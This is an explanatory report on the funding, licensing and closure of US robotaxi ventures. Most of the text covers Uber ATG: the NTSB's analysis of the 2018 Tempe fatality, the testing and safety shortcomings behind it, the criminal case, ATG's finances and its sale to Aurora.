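# How Uber ATG, Argo AI and GM's Cruise were shut down

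## How robotaxi ventures are funded, licensed and closed

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself, with no human driver responsible for the trip. The owners of three well-funded American robotaxi ventures gave them up within about four years. Uber, the ride-hailing company, sold its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in December 2020. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had financed together. General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024.

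The closures are relevant to the AI policy question of whether anyone can stop a private AI effort once large companies have put billions of dollars into it. Answering it requires knowing roughly what the cars do, who pays for them, and who has the authority to order them off the road.

### What the cars do

An automated driving system (ADS) consists of the sensors, software and computers that do the whole driving task within set conditions. It has to perceive what is around the car, predict where each thing will go, and plan a path. ATG's 2018 system is a useful example because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, examined it in detail after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. This account draws on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

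ATG's staff first mapped each route by manually driving a sensor-equipped car along it and recording curbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. The automated driving system (ADS) would switch on only along mapped routes. Each test car, a modified Volvo SUV, carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software combined the sensor readings, tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

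The software relied heavily on an object's class to predict its path. It generally assumed that an object classed as a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue down that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. The software then planned the car's movement, starting from the mapped route and changing speed or steering where an object's predicted path crossed the car's own. The cycle repeated continually, and an early mistake could carry through to planning, so a car might detect an object in good time and still drive toward it because the software had misclassified it.

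Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes the same sequence for its current cars. It says they also have a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, a second braking system and a spare steering motor. A robotaxi needs these backups because its operator cannot count on anyone in the car to step in.

That also separates a robotaxi from the driver assistance that carmakers already sell. The usual scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, is a one-page summary for the public. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the human is fully responsible and must watch the road.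 At Level 3, the system drives, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human fallback within its set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none under any conditions. GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are driver assistance, because a human in the car remains responsible for at least part of the driving. Robotaxi developers aim for Level 4.

A self-driving system's "operational design domain" is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a company designs the system or a regulator permits it. Uber ATG's domain around Tempe excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness.

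Test cars are harder to classify because a safety driver watches the road and takes over when needed. SAE International assigns automation levels by the roles the design gives the human and the machine, regardless of how well either performs. The NTSB therefore described ATG's system as intended to be Level 4, even though ATG's cars still depended on a person at the wheel.

### Where the money goes and who provides it

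A Level 4 system is expensive to develop because it has to handle every case that comes up within its conditions, while a driver assistance system can leave the hard ones to the driver. Uber's research and development spending on its self-driving unit, ATG, rose from $230 million in 2016 to $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Investment in Autonomous Tech Tops $1 Billion Since 2015*. Those sums include a flying-car project, so they overstate the cost of the cars by an unknown amount. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019), citing the same filing as Transport Topics, reported that ATG had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles by the spring of 2019.

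Cruise got as far as carrying paying passengers, and it cost far more. GM (2024) reported that Cruise had costs of $3.58 billion in 2023, close to $10 million a day, and revenue of $102 million.

Robotaxi ventures take in little money, partly because of licensing. California's permit for testing with a safety driver forbids the company to charge passengers, so fares there start only after the company has paid for the fleet, the maps, the engineers and years of test driving. The safety driver is also an expense. A test robotaxi has all the labor cost of a taxi plus the cost of its sensors, and the saving that is supposed to justify the business comes only when the car can run without the driver.

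Early income tends to come from partners. Uber reported revenue of $25 million for ATG and its other technology programs in the last quarter of 2019, all from a collaboration with Toyota, and an adjusted loss of $130 million. GM's consolidated accounts exclude $110 million of automotive revenue as internal to the group, so probably little of Cruise's $102 million in income came from riders. A commercial launch does not quickly close the gap between revenue and spending. Aurora, which bought ATG, started its driverless freight service in April 2025. Its revenue that year was $3 million and its research and development spending was $745 million, according to Reuters' *Aurora Innovation posts FY net loss of USD 816 million*.

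In all three cases, the shortfall was covered mostly by a parent company, the firm that owns or controls the venture (Argo had two, Ford and Volkswagen). Outside investors sometimes take a minority share. In spring 2019, Uber announced that Toyota, SoftBank's Vision Fund and the parts maker Denso had agreed to invest $1 billion in ATG. SoftBank also held preferred shares in Cruise until GM redeemed them in 2022, and at the end of 2023 GM still carried about $1.8 billion of outside holdings in Cruise on its books. Such investors share the cost, but the parent still has to decide whether to continue.

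How often that decision comes up depends on the venture's runway, which is how long its cash will last at its current rate of spending. Cruise began 2023 with $2.9 billion in cash and securities and ended it with $1.3 billion. Its operations used $1.9 billion of cash during the year. Its operating loss was much larger, at $3.48 billion, partly because some costs, such as shares granted to staff, don't use cash. At that rate of cash use, the remaining money would have lasted about eight months. To close a venture in this position, the parent only has to decline to fund it again.

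A parent company that wants to stop funding a robotaxi venture can sell it, as Uber did with ATG. The buyer normally wants the engineers and software and intends to continue the work. The parent can instead wind the venture down, as Ford and Volkswagen did with Argo, in which case the company ceases to exist and its staff and assets disperse. Or it can fold the venture into another department, as GM did with Cruise, and move the people and code to a different product, which in GM's case was driver assistance for private cars. These categories can overlap, since an owner that winds a company down may well rehire some of its engineers. An owner may also have to book an impairment, an accounting charge that records that an investment is worth less than its value on the books. The charge can run to billions of dollars without any cash leaving the company that day, so it is a poor measure of what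 a closure cost.

### Who can order a fleet off the road

In the United States, NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people operate them on public roads. An automated driving system (ADS) fits this division badly because the vehicle is also the driver. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in late 2019, NHTSA had no safety standard for an ADS and did not require one to pass any test. It had issued guidance and invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. Sixteen developers had done so, while California alone had given testing permits to 62.

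States grant permission to operate self-driving cars, and California has the most elaborate system of the states covered here. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a deployment permit for running driverless vehicles for the public. At the start of 2019, only Waymo held a permit to test without a driver, and nobody held a deployment permit.

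The DMV can also suspend or revoke permits, but it has rarely done so. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists actions against two companies: Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, and Cruise, after a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. For years these were the DMV's only penalties, so when it wanted fewer Cruise cars on the street in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Since April 2026 it has been able to order such a cut, restrict the area or hours of operation, or require a person in the car.

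Companies also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV determines whether the cars may operate on public roads, while the CPUC sets the terms on which a company may carry passengers and collect fares. To charge for driverless rides, a company must hold the DMV's deployment permit, carry insurance, and file a passenger safety plan that covers such things as hostile people near the car and riders who need help mid-trip. The DMV permit does not depend on CPUC approval, but if the DMV withdraws the permit, the company can no longer legally charge for driverless rides.

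Cities have no comparable power. In early 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected that local governments should have a say in whether Waymo operated in their cities. CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion that August and told the agency that local control was a matter for a different proceeding.

NHTSA's own powers apply mostly after the fact. It can act when it finds a safety defect, typically through a recall, and it can issue orders, such as the Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes. For an ADS, the repair in a recall may be a software update, and a recall of that kind can interrupt a fleet's service but is not well suited to ending it. Pony.ai's recall covered three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted a code fix the company had already made. Cruise recalled its cars over abrupt braking, and NHTSA closed its investigation in August 2024 after Cruise issued new software.

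NTSB investigates, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it has no power to halt anything. In its letters after Tempe, NTSB (2019) asked only for a reply within 90 days. It wanted NHTSA to make the safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied in March that the voluntary approach was best and that requiring reports would not be appropriate "at this time". NTSB had also asked ATG to finish building a formal safety management system. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that it closed this request in April 2024, more than three years after Uber sold ATG.

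In 2018 Arizona regulated self-driving cars far more lightly than California did. The state had advertised in 2016 that companies needed "no special permits or licensing" (Arizona Department of Transportation, *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). An order that the governor signed on March 1, 2018 required companies that ran cars with nobody inside to state in writing, within 60 days of starting, that their cars met the legal requirements and could reach a safe state if the automated driving system failed. The transportation department had no process for checking whether these statements were true. Companies with a person in the car, including ATG, did not have to file a statement.

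The two states differed in what a company had to show before it started testing. Arizona required almost nothing, yet its governor suspended ATG's testing on March 26, eight days after the Tempe crash.

### Four senses of "stopped"

Both states, then, could halt a fleet, and the parent companies could end their ventures. Whether private AI efforts can be stopped is a larger question, and the word "stopped" covers at least four different events:

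- A fleet leaves the road. A regulator can bring this about, and so can the company itself.
- A venture closes. This is ordinarily the owner's decision, though a regulator may have made the owner's position worse.
- Its technical work ends. Nobody goes on developing what the venture was building, under any name or for any product.
- The whole industry ceases. No company continues to develop or run such cars.

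A robotaxi company can lose its permit and then close while its technical work and the wider industry continue. In an invented case, a carmaker owns a robotaxi company called Larkspur, which runs 200 cars in two cities. One of the cars injures a cyclist, the state suspends Larkspur's permit, and the company takes its fleet off the road. Ten months later the carmaker, which has been losing $1.5 billion a year on Larkspur, dissolves it. The carmaker moves 400 of the engineers, with their perception software, to its driver assistance department, and a trucking start-up hires 60 more. Two rivals still sell driverless rides in the same cities, and one of them leases Larkspur's old depot. A newspaper report that the state had stopped Larkspur would be right about the cars, but it was the carmaker that closed the company.

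## Uber ATG and the Tempe crash, 2015 to 2018

### Why Uber built its own driverless cars

Uber set up ATG in 2015 because its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, believed that a competitor with driverless cars could put the company out of business. Part of every Uber fare pays the driver, so a company that got rid of the driver first could charge less than Uber. Kalanick had told a technology conference in 2014 that with "no other dude in the car" a ride would cost less than owning a vehicle, according to Popular Science's *Uber Powerful*.

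In August 2016, Kalanick told Carson, in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, that if Uber was not at least tied for first, the leader would roll out a far cheaper or far better network, and "then Uber is no longer a thing". He admitted that Uber was still catching up and that some of the necessary technology had yet to be invented, but he expected the contest to take years rather than a decade. Fortune (2016) reported that Jeff Holden, Uber's head of product, thought Uber might not have to be the very first, though he also expected the winner to have a unique edge.

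Uber made up time by hiring people who already worked on the problem. In February 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with Uber on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, and a new Uber research center near its Pittsburgh campus. Uber then hired four of the university's faculty and 36 of its researchers and technicians, and a year later the partners had not collaborated on any project, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). Popular Science reported that the university's robotics engineering center lost 40 or 50 of its roughly 150 researchers. Some of them had been leading funded projects. The center's project income fell from an average of $27 million a year to a projected $14 million. Uber gave the university $5.5 million for robotics faculty and graduate research.

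In the summer of 2016 Uber also bought Otto, a start-up developing self-driving trucks. Uber's recruitment of Waymo engineers led Waymo to sue in 2017, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer whom Uber had hired to lead its self-driving project, had taken thousands of confidential documents with him (Quinn, 2018, *Uber to Pay Waymo $245 million to Settle Dispute*). The companies settled on February 9, 2018, after four days of testimony. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million, and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, according to Fortune (2018). Kalanick had been forced out by then. His successor, Khosrowshahi, expressed regret in *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018) but maintained that no trade secrets had reached Uber.

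The settlement allowed ATG to continue its work. The unit had started with 40 researchers in Pittsburgh, and by March 2018 it employed more than 1,000 people and tested cars in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto, Scottsdale and Tempe.

### The last 5.6 seconds

On the night of March 18, 2018, five weeks after the settlement, an ATG car was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, with only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, inside. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

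The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's own data. The table gives its main steps, with times in seconds before impact.

| Time | Speed (mph) | How the software classed Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
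| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new class | Vasquez takes the wheel |

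The car slowed early on for a right turn it had planned at the next intersection, not in reaction to Herzberg.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, or tracking history. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using that history whenever it changed the object's class. After each change, it therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no known movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted a little longer, the software could use a few positions again. But it still predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane, so it predicted that Herzberg, who was crossing at nearly a right angle, would travel up the left lane and stay clear of the car.

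The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned that goal only to people near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path across the road from her movement, but only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian. ATG almost certainly knew to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers to deal with them, the drivers told investigators that they met them routinely, and the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

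At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right. 0.3 seconds later, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, so the plan would no longer work. The software classified the situation as an emergency, which ATG defined as one requiring braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²) or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second.

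In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. ATG called this "action suppression" and told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not warn the safety driver when the second began.

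After that second, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### What the lost second cost

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. When the emergency began, the car was going 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second. At the system's cap of 7 m/s², its stopping distance was:

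19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 meters, or about 87 feet

Based on the speeds in the table, the car was then only about 22.3 meters from the point of impact. Braking at the cap could not have stopped it in time but would have slowed it a great deal. The speed left after braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* over a distance *d* is √(*v*² − 2*ad*), which here comes to 7.8 meters per second, or about 17 mph.

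During the one-second suppression, the car covered nearly 19 of those 22 meters. Braking at the cap over the remaining 3.6 meters would have slowed it only to about 37 mph. By this simple calculation, the one-second delay added about 20 mph to the speed at impact.

That calculation overstates what the system could do, however, because it assumes that braking reaches full strength at once. ATG limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds left. With that limit included, the stopping distance grows to about 40 meters. The car would have hit Herzberg at around 35 mph, or 30 mph if its slowing for the turn is counted toward the build-up. ATG later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

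Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough by itself. The collision was already unavoidable within the system's limits, so the software would still have chosen an alert and a gradual slowdown. Vasquez would have heard the alert a second earlier, at about the time she looked up. The brakes could have slowed the car harder than the software allowed. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which gives a stopping distance of just under 21 meters. In theory, the car could have stopped less than two meters short of Herzberg, but this doesn't account for the time brakes take to respond.

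The failed predictions mattered more than the delay. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 meters away. With a correct prediction at that point, it could have stopped in about 42 meters without exceeding any of ATG's limits, even with the slow build-up of braking.

### How ATG ran its tests

ATG had relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies like this one, and over the previous months it had removed other protections. Each test car had carried a driver, who watched the road, and a second person in the passenger seat, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to the driver after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision and that it allowed ATG to increase the number of test vehicles. Vasquez had begun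 her training as a note-taker and switched to working alone on October 25.

The change removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. It also gave the driver another task that required looking at a screen, although Vasquez did not use the tablet in the last 19 minutes of the trip.

The Volvo had collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. ATG switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. But ATG's software did not fully replace Volvo's system, which would brake to reduce the severity of a collision as well as to prevent one.

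Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, staged the encounter on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

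ATG prohibited phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointed at every safety driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. ATG kept no record of checks that found nothing, so it could not show how often it had checked. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

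Such a check might have caught the kind of behavior recorded on the night of the crash. Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB considered this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The fleet's record also gave safety drivers little reason to expect trouble. In the 18 months before Tempe, ATG's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the ATG car. Research cited by the NTSB found that people get worse at noticing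 failures as failures become rarer, so a test program needs to supervise its drivers more closely as its software improves. ATG had instead reduced supervision when it removed the second person.

ATG had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, covered the role. ATG had a drug-testing policy but applied it sporadically, and it did not test Vasquez even after the crash. A police drug recognition expert examined her at the scene and found no reason to test her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

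### The causes and the criminal case

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip.

It listed the contributing causes separately:

- ATG assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency. The NTSB traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
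- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The NTSB counted the software's errors in classification and prediction as a risk that ATG had failed to manage, not as a separate item on this list. It reasoned that anyone testing an unfinished system should expect it to fail, and that the danger depends on the backups around it. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash had been "predictable and avoidable".

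There is strong evidence that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. Four days later, police drove the same car slowly toward an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, whom the driver could see from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The dashboard video, in which Herzberg appears only two seconds before impact, makes the road look darker than it was.

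It is less certain what Vasquez was looking at. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. Her streaming account was playing a television show during the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was running on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the video shows where she was looking but not what was on the screen. If her lawyers were right, she was distracted partly by a tool that Uber gave its staff.

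The NTSB does not assign legal liability, so prosecutors had to consider who had committed a crime. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*). Polk was handling the case for Maricopa County, where the crash took place, and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

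Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, the two accounts of what she had been looking at were never tested at trial.

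### The halt and the restart

ATG stopped testing on public roads at all its locations on March 19, the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state on March 26, so ATG could no longer decide on its own to resume there. ATG closed its Tempe operation in May and laid off Vasquez, whom it had suspended after the crash.

The suspension applied only to ATG. Arizona did not change its testing requirements, and in November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that other developers could still test there as ATG had. The board's chairman, Sumwalt (*Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019), told a Senate committee that he remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests. He said that 21 states had no regulations on such testing.

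ATG commissioned an outside review alongside its own and spent nine months making changes. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager. Its engineers moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to lessen the impact of a collision, and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed and to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

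When ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. ATG did this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely, so the result is better evidence that they had fixed these faults than that the system was safe in general.

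ATG resumed public-road testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters with a speed limit of 25 mph. Pennsylvania had published testing guidance that July, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. The state's permits were voluntary, but ATG applied for and received one. It was still limiting itself to the loop when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019.

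The fatality took ATG's fleet off the road and then kept it off most of its former routes, but Uber did not close the unit. ATG still had about 1,000 employees in April 2019, according to VentureBeat, roughly as many as at the time of the crash. Uber was preparing to go public that spring, and it said in its prospectus that it expected to spend more on self-driving cars and its other technology programs in the near term, Axios reported. Uber owned ATG until the end of 2020.

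## Uber's sale of ATG to Aurora, 2019 to 2021

### Outside money before the flotation

Investors kept backing Uber's self-driving work after the Tempe crash. Toyota invested $500 million in Uber in August 2018, five months after the crash, while ATG's cars were still off public roads. The two companies planned to put self-driving Toyota minivans on Uber's network in 2021. On April 18, 2019, Toyota (2019) announced a larger investment in ATG itself, with $667 million from Toyota and Denso together and $333 million from SoftBank's Vision Fund. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion, including the new money. Toyota also promised up to $300 million over three years toward joint development.

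Toyota, Denso and SoftBank invested $1 billion in ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, shortly before Uber sold its shares to the public in May 2019. Somerville (2019), in *Toyota, Denso, SoftBank invest $1B in Uber's AV unit*, described the investment as a much-needed boost for an expensive project. Anyone who bought Uber's shares would also be taking on part of ATG's losses. According to Bloomberg News' *Uber investors pressuring CEO to revamp the self-driving division* (2020), the investment helped silence critics because Uber no longer had to pay for ATG alone.

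To receive the investment, Uber moved ATG into a new subsidiary, Apparate USA LLC. The subsidiary's audited accounts appear in Aurora Innovation's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), which Aurora filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission after buying ATG. They show that the deal closed on July 2, 2019, and that the $1 billion bought preferred units representing 13.8% of the subsidiary. These units had no general voting rights, so Uber kept control.

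In return, the investors got substantial protection. Their units earned a 4.5% annual dividend, which ATG could add to what it owed them instead of paying in cash. If Uber sold ATG, they could take the greater of their original investment plus unpaid dividends or their percentage of the price. From July 2026, SoftBank could also make Uber buy its units on similar terms. Although the investors supplied the cash, Uber kept much of the risk, because a fall in ATG's value would reduce the value of Uber's own holding first. The $7.25 billion valuation was therefore generous, because it priced Uber's ordinary units as if they carried the investors' guarantees.

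### How long the money would last

Bloomberg News reported in September 2020 that ATG was using about $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021. At that rate, $1 billion lasts two years, which from July 2019 would take ATG only to the middle of 2021. Toyota's development fees account for the other six months. They came in installments of $50 million every half-year, so the runway was:

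$1,000 million ÷ ($500 million − $100 million) = 2.5 years

ATG's accounts, as Aurora Innovation published them, bear this out.

| $ million | July to December 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (almost all from Toyota) | 42 | 100 |
| Costs | 416 | 800 |
| Net loss | 365 | 696 |
| Cash used in operations | 185 | 392 |
| Cash left at the end of the period | 788 | 353 |

ATG's cash fell by $435 million in 2020, including spending on equipment and on tax payments for its investors. Without Toyota's fees, it would have fallen by $535 million. At the 2020 pace, the remaining $353 million would have lasted until about October 2021.

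As at Cruise, ATG's net loss was much larger than the cash it used. In 2020 the non-cash costs included $113 million in share awards to staff and $94 million in charges from Uber that ATG settled in equity. Uber put less than $1 million in cash into the subsidiary at the start, along with ATG's equipment, leases and technology. For the next year and a half, almost all the cash ATG used came from Toyota, Denso and SoftBank.

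Uber still had to report the losses because it owned most of ATG. Its results combine ATG with Elevate, its flying-taxi project, and give an adjusted loss that excludes share awards, depreciation, interest and tax. By that measure, the two lost $124 million in the third quarter of 2019 and $130 million in the fourth. In the same quarters of 2020, they lost $104 million and $72 million, according to Uber's results for each quarter. The loss was shrinking but still made up about a sixth of Uber's total adjusted loss in both quarters of 2020.

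### What the cars could do

ATG had little progress to show potential investors. In September 2020 The Information, a technology news site, published an insider account saying that after five years and about $2.5 billion, ATG's car could not drive more than half a mile without encountering a problem. It quoted a leaked 1,500-word email that a manager in the unit had sent to Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, three weeks earlier. The manager wrote that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers" and warned of a disaster.

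The $2.5 billion figure is plausible. Uber's research figures for 2016 to 2018 and ATG's costs from July 2019 to the end of 2020 total about $2.3 billion, excluding 2015 and the first half of 2019. The half-mile figure can't be compared with other developers' published figures because a "problem" could be anything from a clumsy stop to a near-collision. The email also came from a critic in a unit that was by then full of infighting.

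Bloomberg News, relying on unnamed insiders, reported that ATG was replacing the software platform it had licensed from Carnegie Mellon University since 2015. The engineers had planned for this to take six months but by then expected it to take more than 18. Early in 2020, cars running the new platform sometimes lost computing power and stopped after a few hundred yards. ATG had fewer than ten cars a week on public roads, although it had built more than 250 by the spring of 2019. The cars drove themselves only some of the time in Pittsburgh and not at all in Washington. Uber did not mention that people were driving the Washington cars when it announced that its test vehicles had returned to the city's streets.

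Uber's rivals were further along. Lyft had passed 100,000 rides in Las Vegas in cars supplied by Motional, another self-driving developer, and Cruise had made 50,000 grocery deliveries during the pandemic. Many of those vehicles still had safety drivers, so the totals are weak evidence of how well the software drove. But they were milestones these companies could show investors, while Khosrowshahi had few to offer, according to Bloomberg.

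An investor in ATG and its eventual buyer described its work more favorably. SoftBank's Rajeev Misra praised its "significant progress" when the Vision Fund invested in 2019, and Aurora (2020) credited it with "tremendous headway" on the day it announced the purchase. Neither company was likely to publicly criticize technology it was investing in or buying.

### Falling income and impatient shareholders

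Before the pandemic, Uber had already promised to lose less money. It lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and in February 2020 it moved its target for a first profit a year earlier, to the end of 2020 (Abril, 2020, *Uber promises ‘profit’ milestone this year. Here’s its plan*). The promised profit excluded several major expenses.

Demand for rides then fell sharply. Uber reported ride revenue of $790 million in the second quarter of 2020, down from $2,376 million in the same quarter of 2019. The value of rides booked was still down by half at the end of the year. The drop was especially damaging because rides were the profitable part of Uber. The segment's adjusted profit fell from $2.07 billion in 2019 to $1.17 billion in 2020, while food delivery grew quickly at a loss. Uber postponed its profit target to 2021.

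The pandemic also led ATG to briefly suspend all testing except simulation. In the second quarter, ATG spent $11 million on severance and wrote off $47 million after abandoning an office in San Francisco.

Uber's two largest shareholders, SoftBank and the venture firm Benchmark, had meanwhile been privately urging Khosrowshahi to find more investors for ATG and rethink its strategy. SoftBank had also invested in ATG itself, through preferred units. Bloomberg News reported that one option was to publish ATG's code for outside programmers to develop, much as Google had done with Android. Benchmark's Bill Gurley thought this could raise Uber's share price by as much as 20%. Eric Meyhofer, who ran ATG, thought it was too complicated and said it "opens a can of worms". Another option was to continue with more money from Toyota, Denso and perhaps others.

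Uber had also agreed to put other companies' cars on its network in case its own car came late or not at all. But by September 2020 its work with Daimler was on hold, and several of the ATG employees who favored a similar arrangement with Motional had left.

Uber ended 2020 with $6.8 billion in unrestricted cash and short-term investments, enough to cover ATG's spending for more than a decade if it had spent on nothing else. It was still investing heavily in delivery. In July 2020 it had agreed to buy the delivery company Postmates for $2.65 billion in shares, a deal that VentureBeat described as part of a turn away from long-term, capital-intensive bets.

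### The terms of the sale

Uber and Aurora signed their agreement on December 7, 2020. Aurora was a start-up of about 600 people under Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project. Another founder, Drew Bagnell, had worked at ATG. The main terms are in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), the notice a listed company files when something important happens:

- Aurora would acquire ATG through a series of mergers.
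- Uber would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora at closing.
- Uber would hold about 26% of Aurora. With ATG's outside investors and the employees who moved to Aurora, the combined stake would be about 40%.
- The two companies would work together on launching self-driving vehicles on Uber's network.

Aurora announced that Khosrowshahi would join its board, and Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that Uber would name a second director. The shares Uber bought for $400 million carried the right to elect two directors, which gave Uber influence over Aurora but not control. The sale closed on January 19, 2021.

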